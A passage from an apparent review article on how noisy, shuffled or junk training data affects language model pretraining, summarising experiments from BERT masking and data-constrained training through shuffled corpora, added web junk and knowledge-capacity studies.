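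The artificial tasks that helped in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments all required a model to find a particular earlier position in the sequence, such as an opening bracket, and the models became better at retrieving words from earlier in a text. A task that required only remembering which tokens had appeared lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The largest benchmark gains came on LAMBADA, where Guo and colleagues' larger model also improved much more than it did on PIQA. If recurrent networks teach the same retrieval skill, they would help with clean and noisy corpora alike. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, and the fading memory of such a network doesn't obviously require a model to find one exact position.

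## Corrupting the input but keeping the correct answer

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to predict the noise as well as read it. Some researchers corrupt only the input. If "violet" overwrites "leaves" in "The ferry leaves the old harbour", the correct prediction after "The ferry" is still "leaves", but the model reads "violet" when it predicts later words.

The model therefore doesn't need to reserve probability for noise. Doing so at a 15% noise rate could add up to 0.16 nats to its loss on clean text. The program also usually picks new random positions to corrupt on each pass through the corpus, so a word missing from one pass is probably readable in the next. Tolerance of this kind of noise is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would tolerate permanent damage to its corpus. Most researchers who use this noise hope to improve the model, not to imitate dirty data.

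### Masking in BERT and span corruption in T5

*Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used noisy inputs to improve language models and translation systems. *BERT* (2018) made repairing corrupted input the main training task. The training program chooses 15% of the tokens, and the model has to recover the originals from the text on both sides. Of the chosen tokens, 80% become a special mask token, 10% become random tokens and 10% stay the same. The program doesn't always use the mask because the mask never appears when people later fine-tune the model.

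The T5 model, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), learned from a similar exercise called span corruption. In the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the program might remove "for inviting" and "last" and put a different marker in each gap. The model reads the altered sentence and writes the missing words, labelled with the matching markers.

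Guo and colleagues' span-level noise has almost the same name as T5's span corruption but is a different operation, because they don't mark the corrupted spans and the model has to predict the random tokens. T5 trained on clean documents and only had to produce real text and markers. Its 15% corruption rate describes the difficulty of the training task, so it doesn't mean that 15% of the corpus was noise.

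### Many passes over 75 million tokens

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Michael Chen and colleagues added input noise to ordinary next-token prediction. They were preparing for a future in which developers have plenty of computing power but so little good text that they must train on the same documents many times. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of filtered web text, about a fortieth of the amount that would use computing power most efficiently at that size. Most runs went through this text 100 times.

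Without noise, the loss on clean held-out text reached its minimum after 16 passes over the corpus and then rose for the rest of training, as the model memorised the corpus. Every kind of input noise tested delayed this minimum and lowered it.

| Input noise | Lowest clean loss | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 5% random tokens | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
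| 30% random tokens | 3.865 | 44 |
| 15% masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% masked | 3.923 | 40 |

With 15% random tokens, the minimum loss was 0.174 nats lower, which cuts perplexity by 16%. By the 28th pass, a typical token had appeared intact about 24 times and overwritten about four times. The loss figures have no error bars, so the small difference between 15% and 30% random tokens could be due to chance. The advantage of random tokens over masks is larger and appears at both rates.

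Michael Chen and colleagues varied the training task in two other ways. Training the model on half the sequences backwards gave a minimum of 3.910. Training it to predict a token up to five places ahead, though usually still the next one, gave 3.870. The best result, 3.805, came from combining both with 5% random tokens. With 15% random tokens, the same combination reached only 3.879. The researchers argue that predicting further ahead depends on reliable nearby context, which heavier noise destroys.

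They then lowered the learning rate at the end of training, as developers normally do, and the gains remained. The minimum fell to 4.000 without noise, 3.826 with 15% random tokens, and 3.792 with the best combination.

The benchmark results are less convincing. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 41.0% to 42.5% with random tokens and to 42.9% with the best combination. But most of the combination's gain came from one test, COPA, where accuracy rose from 50% to 58%. The average gain on the other four was less than half a percentage point.

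### Why random tokens might beat masks

Michael Chen and colleagues suggest that a random token is plausible but wrong, so the model has to work out from the context that it doesn't belong, whereas a mask marks the gap. They also point out that the mask never appears when the model is in use, a mismatch that also worried BERT's developers.

"Plausible" seems too strong for a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of about 150,000, since the clean GPT-2 in Yuan and colleagues' test gave random tokens low probabilities. A better argument is that random replacement makes it harder for the model to rely on one memorised cue, because even an ordinary word could be wrong. When a program uses only masks, every unmasked token is correct.

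Shin and Kim worked out how much a model should trust what it reads, using an artificial source in which each token depends only on the one before. Suppose the program replaces each token with probability p, drawing evenly from a vocabulary of V tokens. If the token c makes up a share π(c) of the clean corpus, the probability that a c in the input is genuine is

α = (1 − p)·π(c) / [(1 − p)·π(c) + p/V].

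The best prediction is then

α × (what normally follows c) + (1 − α) × (overall token frequencies).

With p = 15% and a vocabulary of 64,000, a token that makes up 1% of the corpus is genuine more than 99.9% of the time. A token that occurs once in a million is genuine only 27% of the time, so the model should largely ignore it. A real model can use the rest of the passage to judge whether a token is genuine, but its predictions should still shift towards average frequencies, though more weakly.

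Older language models counted short word sequences and used a similar fallback, called smoothing, when a sequence was too rare for its count to be reliable. Xie and colleagues drew this connection, but *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues that noise in the context alone matches classical smoothing only in special cases, such as when every context has the same chance of replacement and the replacements follow natural word frequencies. Drawing replacements evenly from the whole vocabulary doesn't meet that condition, because it makes the model discount rare words far more than common ones.

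### When the text is not scarce

Relying less on good context lowers a model's accuracy from the start, and helps only once the model begins to overfit. When Shin and Kim gave a model so much text from the artificial source that it hardly repeated, 15% random replacement raised its loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. They then trained 336-million-parameter models on 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text, with a learning-rate schedule fitted to each length of training. With two passes over the text, replacement raised the lowest loss by 0.06 nats in both languages. With four passes it made almost no difference, and with eight it lowered the lowest loss by 0.17 nats in Korean and 0.10 in Japanese.

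The noise didn't stop the models from memorising. On one artificial source, the share of 50-token training passages that a model could reproduce exactly rose from 55% to 79%, but its loss on new text rose much less after reaching its minimum than it did without noise. Replacement raised the final loss by 0.06 nats on one of the ten real corpora, a set of census records in a rigid format.

Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, report benefits from masking with much more training text. They masked 15% of the input while training 1.1-billion-parameter models on up to 200 billion tokens. After further training on long texts, the model trained with masking found a fact hidden in a long document 98.2% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the model trained without it. They suggest that masking leads a model to concentrate its attention on fewer tokens.

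General ability improved less. The reported average accuracy on seven other tests rose from 46.2% to 47.8%, but the ordinary model's individual scores average 46.8%, not 46.2%. Nearly all of the remaining one-point gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which both models did worse than they would have by always answering yes. Masking may therefore help with retrieval even when text is plentiful, but these scores are not evidence that it makes a model better overall.

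### Weight decay may do most of the same work

Weight decay is already a standard defence against overfitting. It shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update, so they stay large only if the data continually reinforces them. Michael Chen and colleagues set it to 0.033, which is low for so many repetitions.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that much stronger weight decay greatly reduced loss. A 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens of text reached a loss of 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1. Increasing the weight decay, and tuning the learning rate and number of passes to match, lowered the loss to 3.42. This improvement of 0.46 nats is more than twice the largest improvement in the experiment with 75 million tokens.

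They then added masking on top, training the model on both the clean sequence and a masked copy:

loss = loss on the clean input + λ × loss on the masked input.

Both terms use the original tokens as the correct answers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Masking helped in every matched comparison, over five random seeds at each of five model sizes, but the gain was only about 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. The researchers estimate that, starting with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method saves text but not computing power, because the extra term adds a second pass through the model at every step.

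Much of the gain in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from making up for weak weight decay. But Xu and colleagues tested masks, not random tokens, and random tokens did better than masks in the earlier experiment. Shin and Kim raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that random replacement still removed 46% of the late rise in loss on Korean text and 39% on computer code. They didn't tune the whole training recipe as thoroughly as Xu and colleagues did, though, and neither group tested random replacement with fully tuned weight decay.

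### Whether noisy training protects against damaged prompts

A model trained to predict the right word from damaged text might cope better with damaged prompts. Xu and colleagues' results hint at this. Many of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's predictions that masking improved most came after rare names, mixed scripts, broken words or messy web text. But masking also made many predictions much worse. It lowered the loss by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of tokens and raised it by at least 1 nat on 5.4%. Messy contexts may be just as common among the predictions that worsened most.

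Models also tolerate a good deal of damage without any such practice. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how finished models recover from damaged prompts. They did not corrupt pre-training data. They took five public models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters and damaged part of each question or passage in four ways:

- deleting words
- replacing words with function words such as "of"
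- shuffling the letters inside words
- inserting irrelevant sentences

Deletion and replacement did the most harm, misspelling did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least. Performance fell more on questions about facts in a passage than on multiple-choice questions.

To see whether recovery requires training on noise, they also trained small models from scratch on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The main model, with 4 million parameters, still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were wrong or missing. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from a run on a clean sequence into a run on a damaged one. In the first layer, this had the most effect at the damaged positions. In later layers, it had more effect at the intact positions, and finally at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

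Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with half the numbers corrupted let the small model tolerate 90% corruption at the same accuracy, and barely changed its accuracy on clean sequences. When 90% of the numbers were corrupted during fine-tuning, accuracy on clean sequences fell to 60%. Number sequences are an easy case, though, because a few intact numbers can reveal the whole pattern, whereas a deleted name in a sentence may be impossible to recover. Llama-3-8B improved clearly on questions about passages but less on multiple-choice questions.

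Model size also affects how well a model tolerates typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) put one typo into definitions from which a model had correctly guessed the word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, but only to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version. A fair test of noisy training would therefore have to compare models of the same size.

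No published experiment seems to have pre-trained one language model on corrupted inputs with correct targets and another on clean inputs, then tested both on damaged prompts. The closest work is in machine translation. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) randomly deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped letters in up to 40% of the words in the source sentences, but kept the correct translations as targets. It then tested the models on real misspellings, collected mainly from Wikipedia corrections.

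The noise raised the BLEU score for translating German into English from 12.5 to 23.3 when about 39% of the German words were misspelled. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. The score on clean German fell only from 34.2 to 33.5. Scores for French and Czech also improved on heavily misspelled text, but the method made little difference on Reddit posts, whose slang and unusual vocabulary aren't random spelling errors.

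The results depended heavily on the type of noise. Deleting letters helped most, while substituting letters on its own gave a slightly worse score than training without noise. Karpukhin and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study, which used only swaps and substitutions, found no protection against real misspellings. Overwriting whole tokens at random resembles a typing error even less, so although it lowers loss on clean text, that doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a misspelled question well.

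## Shuffled words and random strings added to web text

Researchers have also tested how much pre-training depends on word order in masked models like BERT. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within each sentence of a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, then trained RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, on the result. The model did nearly as well on standard tests as one trained on normal text. More recent experiments add shuffled documents to normal text. Small models do worse with the extra documents, but larger ones can do better.

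### Shuffling every sentence

Sinha and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on 16 gigabytes of text. Their shuffling program moved every word to a different place in its sentence. In milder versions, it kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together. For a harsher comparison, they built a corpus by drawing words at random according to how common they are, which removes nearly all information about which words occur together. They trained three models on each corpus.

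Each model was then fine-tuned on normal text for each test. Average accuracy was only 3.3 points lower for the models trained on fully shuffled sentences and 1.3 points lower when groups of four words stayed together, but it was 18 points lower for the models trained on randomly drawn words. Most of the benefit of pre-training therefore seemed to come from learning which words occur in the same sentence.

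But fine-tuning hid some of the damage. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning text, accuracy fell noticeably on most of the tests, so the models had been learning about word order during fine-tuning. In another test, without fine-tuning, models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The boxes on the shelf is/are". Those trained on shuffled sentences chose correctly only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

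Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, fine-tuned the same models for harder tests. One type of question is about pronouns, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out that "he" is Sid, a model has to know who explained the theory to whom. The last three rows of this table are from their tests, and the others are from Sinha and colleagues' tests. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

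| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Randomly drawn words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Singular or plural verb, no fine-tuning | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 72.8 | 60.4 | 30.3 |
| Pronouns (Winograd schemas) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
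| Pronouns, with easy cues filtered out (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |

On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, shuffling the training sentences removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. On the Winograd schemas, the model trained on shuffled sentences did no better than the one trained on randomly drawn words.

### Traces of the original order

The shuffled corpus also contained more information about word order than it seemed to. Ravishankar and colleagues gave a simple classifier a model's features for two words from a normal sentence and trained it to tell which word came first. It was right 80% of the time with features from the model trained on normal text and 72% with features from the one trained on shuffled text. With features from a model that had no information about positions, it was right only half the time.

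One reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If the tokenizer splits "harbourmaster" into "harbour" and "master", those two tokens stay together and in order wherever the word ends up. A model can learn from such pairs that neighbouring positions are related.

Short sentences also keep some of their order by chance. If every word of "thank you all" must move, the only possible results are "you all thank" and "all thank you", and each keeps one of the original pairs of neighbours. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after tokenization, traces of the original order were fainter but still present. They attributed this to a link between the length of a sentence and the words in it. "Thank", for example, is common in short, formulaic sentences.

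Related names, such as France and Paris, can still appear together in a shuffled sentence. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested Sinha and colleagues' models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". On questions about which country something belongs to, the model trained on shuffled sentences got 31.9% right, the normal one 29.6%, and the one trained on randomly drawn words 16.2%. Shuffling therefore seems to have done little harm to this kind of knowledge.

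The results for capital cities are harder to interpret. The shuffled model scored 29.7% and the normal one 23.1%, but the model trained on randomly drawn words scored 22.3%. Its training data contained hardly any evidence about which city belongs to which country, so something else, perhaps similar spellings, must account for much of the score on this test.

### GPT-2 and impossible languages

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on rearranged English to test a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. Unlike masked models, GPT-2 predicts each token only from the ones before it. The training corpus, BabyLM, has about 100 million words and approximates the amount of language a child might encounter. The researchers trained five models on each language, and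 each model went through the corpus about 10 to 12 times.

In some of the languages, the tokens in each sentence were shuffled at random. In others, they were shuffled by a fixed rule, such as one order for all five-token sentences and another for all six-token ones. Other languages were made by shuffling tokens within small windows, reversing sentences, or moving verb endings four words to the right. Models learned normal English more easily than any of the shuffled languages. Shuffles within very small windows were the next easiest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then random ones.

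Kallini and colleagues tested each model on the language it was trained on, so these results don't show how well a model trained on shuffled text predicts normal English. A random shuffle also makes text less predictable even for a perfect model, by up to 1.5 nats per word in a ten-word sentence. A fixed shuffle doesn't raise a perfect model's loss, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. The extra loss on fixed shuffles is therefore better evidence that unnatural word orders are hard for GPT-2 to learn.

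Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the test with a smaller version of the corpus and with larger models. This table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on the matching normal one.

| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
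| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |

The larger models were better at learning fixed rules, but the gap for random shuffles did not shrink, because random shuffles have no rule to learn. Jia and colleagues only fine-tuned these larger models, which had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the results don't show how model size affects pre-training on a damaged corpus.

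Linguists disagree about what such experiments prove. Hunter, in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that Kallini et al. omit the comparison that matters, between impossible languages and languages whose rules depend on phrases. Yang et al. (2025) found that GPT-2 could largely, but not perfectly, tell real languages from impossible ones.

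The later paper *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) adjusts the degree of disorder with a single number, θ, which controls how far words tend to move. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely, and as θ grows, the sentence approaches its original order. At θ = 1, "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the". Large negative values reverse the sentence.

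### Adding junk to a web crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether junk still harms a model that also trains on all the original text. They began with an unfiltered random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An automatic filter recognises only about 28% of the sample as English, so their baseline already contained plenty of web noise, unlike the clean corpora in most of the experiments so far.

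The added text was either random strings or shuffled documents. The random strings used a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words, each made of three to eight random letters, placed in random order, as in "htb hqovl bwdws wesqae". The shuffled documents were web pages from outside the pool, with all the words in each page shuffled. The largest mixture contained eight times as much shuffled text as original text, so only about 11% of the mixture was undamaged.

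Shuffling a whole page destroys more order than shuffling a sentence. Random word order can raise the loss by as much as 5.9 nats per word on a 1,000-word page, compared with 1.5 in a ten-word sentence. But the words remain whole, so a model can still learn how tokens combine into words and which words tend to occur on the same page.

The random strings are more predictable than random tokens because the invented words recur throughout the corpus and a model can learn them. The loss on each word is about 20 nats when a model has to predict it letter by letter, including where it ends, but only ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, once the model has learned the list. Learning the list doesn't help the model predict real text.

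Mohri and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, using a separate run for each training length. They measured average loss on three English datasets: C4, educational web pages, and synthetic texts.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of junk, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, training on any mixture with shuffled documents except the largest gave a lower loss than training on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues expect the largest mixture to eventually give a lower loss than the pool too, because its loss was still falling when they stopped training at 100 billion tokens.

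Random strings harmed the smaller models less than shuffled documents did, but they also brought less benefit. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text confuses a small model because it uses real words, whereas random strings are easy to distinguish from ordinary text. In larger models, most mixtures with random strings performed nearly as well as the pool but no better, though adding 20% of random strings improved on it. The researchers suggest that the strings may have limited overfitting, or may resemble ordinary text just enough to help, since they also consist of short words separated by spaces.

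Results on three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

### No text lost from the pool

Because the junk is added to the pool and replaces none of it, the model can still learn from all the original text, although at any given length of training it has been through the pool fewer times. This is what a model has trained on after 11 billion tokens:

| Corpus | Size (billion tokens) | Passes over the corpus | Tokens from the pool (billion) |
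|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 0.67 | 16.4 | 11.0 |
| Pool + 200% shuffled | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Pool + 800% shuffled | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The model with 200% shuffled text had therefore caught up with the pool-only model after a third as much training on the pool. As in Ru and colleagues' experiment, the junk replaced only repeated passes over the same text. With 800% shuffled text, a model needs about 100 billion training tokens to go through the pool as often as the pool-only model does in 11 billion, which may be why it had not caught up when training stopped.

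If the original text were plentiful, adding junk would probably be a bad use of training time. Mohri and colleagues deliberately ignore this cost. They judge a dataset D by the lowest loss anyone can get from it,

L*(D) = the minimum of loss(D, M, N) over all M and N,

where M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training steps. By this standard, a dataset can be better even if it takes much more computation to get the benefit. A developer with a fixed budget might still do better without the shuffled text.

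Peng and Jin also ran a version of their wrong-target experiment with a fixed number of steps, so that noise replaced some of the clean data. They report that the loss on clean text again rose only modestly.

The shuffled pages also contain information that the pool lacks. Mohri and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Paris". After shuffling, "France" and "Paris" still occur together, so a model can learn that they are connected. Zhao and colleagues' results on countries support this, although in those experiments both names had to be in the same sentence. On a shuffled web page, the two names may be hundreds of words apart, among many unrelated names.

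The shuffled text may help by adding new information, but it also makes the corpus larger, so the model repeats the pool less often and has less opportunity to overfit. The improvement with 20% random strings suggests that this could matter, since those strings contain no facts. To separate the two effects, researchers could add shuffled copies of pages already in the pool, which would dilute it just as much without adding new words or facts. If these copies helped as much as shuffled new pages, new information would not explain the improvement.

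### The first tokens of a document

Shuffled documents harmed predictions at the start of a text. Mohri and colleagues compared the 330-million-parameter model trained on the pool alone with one trained on the pool plus 200% shuffled text, this time measuring loss on other Common Crawl pages. The model trained with shuffled text had lower average loss over whole documents, but it had no advantage on the first token.

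At that point a model can't know whether a document is shuffled, so it has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose 5% of normal pages begin with "The", but only 1% of shuffled pages do. If two thirds of the training documents are shuffled, the best prediction for "The" is

1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 1% = 2.3%.

On a normal page that begins with "The", the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.8 nats. The model also has no earlier text to which it could apply what it has learned about related words.

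The model can usually identify the kind of document after a few words, so its initial uncertainty adds very little to the average loss over the whole document. The same is true for separate sequences of random tokens. A real model may need more words on some web pages, because menus and product lists look like shuffled text.

Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to avoid this problem, since no model can use evidence it has not yet read. They consider the problem unimportant because people rarely use a model to predict only the first few tokens of a document. A developer who knew which documents were shuffled could avoid it by putting a special marker at the start of each shuffled document.

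### Why size matters

Mohri and colleagues' results suggest but don't prove that a larger model would have coped better with the half-swapped documents in Subramanyam and colleagues' scaling experiment. Those documents were damaged differently, and random tokens broke up the text that remained in each one.

Size had the opposite effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where larger models, and especially deeper ones, diverged more often. But Zhang and colleagues put random tokens inside documents and measured whether training collapsed, while Mohri and colleagues kept junk in separate documents and measured the loss of models that trained successfully. Mohri and colleagues' 330-million-parameter model had 18 layers and their 1-billion-parameter model had 17, so their experiment also provides little evidence about very deep models. A large model might be more likely to fail during training,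 yet make better use of a noisy corpus if training stays stable.

It isn't clear what small models lack, but they have plenty of room to store the invented words. Recording all 10,000 takes less than 300,000 bits, while the smallest model's parameters hold 480 million bits at 32 bits each. Part of the problem may be training time. The smallest model's loss was still falling after 100 billion tokens, so training on useful text instead of junk could still have improved it. Mohri and colleagues propose instead that small models can't keep their processing of junk separate from their processing of useful text.

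### Proposition 7.1

They illustrate this idea with a much simpler model that turns a list of numbers, x, into another list, y, by multiplying it by a matrix. The data comes from several tasks, such as predicting normal text and predicting junk. Task i makes up a share pᵢ of the data, and its correct output is

y = uᵢ(vᵢ · x) + ξ.

Here vᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the inputs, uᵢ is a fixed list of numbers multiplied by that sum, and ξ is unpredictable noise. The model's matrix has a limited rank, r, so it can carry at most r independent weighted sums from input to output. The rank stands in for the size of a language model.

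The main assumption is that inputs from different tasks point in directions at right angles to each other, so it is always possible to tell which task an input comes from. Proposition 7.1 then gives the lowest possible average squared error:

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + average of |ξ|².

The σ's measure how much the model gains from each independent weighted sum, in decreasing order, and ρ is the number of sums that all the tasks together need. (Formally, the σ's are the singular values of M\*Σ^½, where M\* is the sum of the matrices uᵢvᵢᵀ and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all the data.) A model whose rank r is below ρ has to leave out the least valuable sums. Once r reaches ρ, only the unpredictable noise remains.

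Take two tasks and leave out the random noise. For clean text, the input is always (1, 0) and the correct output is (1, 0). For junk, the input is (0, 1) and the correct output is (0, 1). The two values of σ² are then simply the shares of clean text and junk. These are the squared errors of the best model in each case:

| Rank | Share of junk | Error on clean text | Error on junk |
|---|---|---|---|
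| 1 | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Any | 0 | 0 |

A rank-1 model can learn only one of the tasks, so it learns the more common one. It predicts clean text perfectly when junk makes up 40% of the data, but at 67% it learns the junk and fails completely on clean text. A rank-2 model learns both tasks, however much junk there is.

Real text involves many tasks, some much rarer than others, so a small model of this kind would lose its rarest skills first, as common junk took up the capacity they needed. Mohri and colleagues also point out that ordinary training methods should find the best solution once the rank is high enough, because there are then no poor solutions for them to get stuck in.

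The result depends on the model being able to tell the tasks apart from their inputs. Suppose clean text and junk now both have the input (1, 0) but still have different correct outputs. With 67% junk, the best prediction is the weighted average, (1/3, 2/3), which gives a squared error of 0.89 on clean text. A higher rank doesn't help, because the input doesn't indicate which answer is correct. The same problem arises with the first token of a document and with a random token that appears without warning in the middle of a good sentence.

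The proposition also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover overfitting or the training time that junk takes up. It can explain why junk stops doing harm, but not why Mohri and colleagues' larger models did better with shuffled documents than without them, because the tasks in the proposition share no inputs and learning one never helps with another. Mohri and colleagues offer the theory as an explanation after the fact, and they did not examine the internals of their language models to see whether the larger ones process junk separately.

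## Fluent text with useless or false content

A model can usually recognise a random string or a shuffled page within a few words. But "The capital of France is Copenhagen" is identical to the true sentence until the last word. A model of any size that trains on both sentences has to divide its probability between Paris and Copenhagen. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital if it saw the false sentence often enough, even though their larger models coped well with shuffled text.

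Fluent text can also be accurate but useless, like a list of serial numbers. It doesn't contradict anything, but a model may still use capacity memorising it.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

Average loss is a poor measure of what a model knows, because most tokens in a sentence don't state facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead estimated how many bits of factual knowledge a model stores. They invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program turned these facts into short biographies, varying the wording and sentence order each time a person appeared.

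Because the facts are random, it is possible to calculate exactly how much there is to learn. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and two pronouns. That makes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so it takes 47.6 bits to specify one. A model that knows only the lists of options has a total loss of at least 33.0 nats on one person's facts, and a model that knows the facts perfectly has a loss of zero. In between,

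bits stored per person = 47.6 − 1.44 × loss.

The loss here is the sum, not the average, over the tokens that state the facts. Multiplying by 1.44 converts it from nats to bits. Allen-Zhu and Li add the information in the names, since the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. For a million people, this adds about 7.3 bits per person, bringing the total to 55 million bits. A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it has stored divided by its number of parameters.

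Without junk, the GPT-2 models could store about 2 bits per parameter if each person appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a million people takes about 27 million parameters.

### Seven eighths junk

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people. With 200,000 useful people appearing 100 times each, a junk person appeared only about 1.4 times on average, too rarely for the model to learn much about them. (The paper gives 0.2 times, which seems to leave out a factor of seven.)

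With the junk added, the models trained eight times as long, so they saw the useful data about each person as often as before, but they still stored far less of it. This table converts the reported reductions into approximate bits per parameter.

| Appearances of each useful person | No junk | 7/8 junk | 7/8 junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 | 1 |
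| 600 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | – |

At 100 appearances, junk reduced capacity by a factor of up to 20, which Guo and colleagues cite as a danger of low-quality data. Allen-Zhu and Li report a reduction by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 appearances, but their baseline is 100 appearances without junk. Compared with 1,000 appearances without junk, capacity fell by a factor of about 2.6.

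The kind of junk mattered a great deal. When the junk biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. Those people's facts come to 47,600 bits, which about 24,000 parameters can hold, and once the model has learned them, repeating them adds no new information.

Longer training recovered much of the lost capacity, so the junk seems mainly to slow learning. This may be because each new junk biography changes the parameters to fit facts the model will rarely see again, which partly undoes what it has learned from useful biographies. The experiments with meaningless random tokens did not measure stored facts in this way, so their small rises in clean loss don't rule out a larger drop in the number of rare facts stored.

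### Good text can crowd out facts too

A model can fail to learn facts even when the rest of its training text is good. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with educational web pages. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25% of its training data, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. Training for longer hardly helped. At 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

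Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited space. To lower its overall loss as much as possible, a model should store whatever saves the most loss per bit. A fact that rarely comes up saves little, so below a certain frequency the space is better used for patterns in web text. Their theory predicts how the minimum frequency depends on the number of parameters M:

minimum frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

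Here α is the exponent of the power law by which loss on web text falls as models grow. The measured α of about 0.28 predicts an exponent of 1.28, but the observed exponent was 1.15. At 1.15, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that are 2.2 times rarer.

The theory also predicts that deleting some facts can help a model learn more facts in total, because the remaining ones then appear more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of a set of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues deleted 44% of the set but kept the biographies' share of the training data the same, the model recalled about 40% of the original set.

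Limited space is a less convincing explanation for Allen-Zhu and Li's result. The people in their junk data hardly ever reappeared, so an ideal model would have gained almost nothing by storing them. More appearances also restored much of the lost capacity in their experiment, whereas 3,000 appearances did not help in Gu and colleagues'.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) continued training four finished models on Twitter posts to test the effect of real low-value text. It defined junk either by a post's popularity and length or by the quality of its content. All four models showed some tendency to get worse as the share of junk rose. The junk posts had as rich a vocabulary as the others, so repetitive wording doesn't explain the damage. But the models had already learned from ordinary text, so the results may not apply to training from scratch.

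### Marking the source

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography. At 100 appearances, the reduction in capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 appearances, the model stored as much as one trained without junk on 100 appearances. The token had no preset meaning, but the model could learn during training that the facts after the token came up again and were worth storing.

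They suggest putting the web address at the start of each document, so that a model can learn which sites are worth memorising. Later experiments tried this on real web text:

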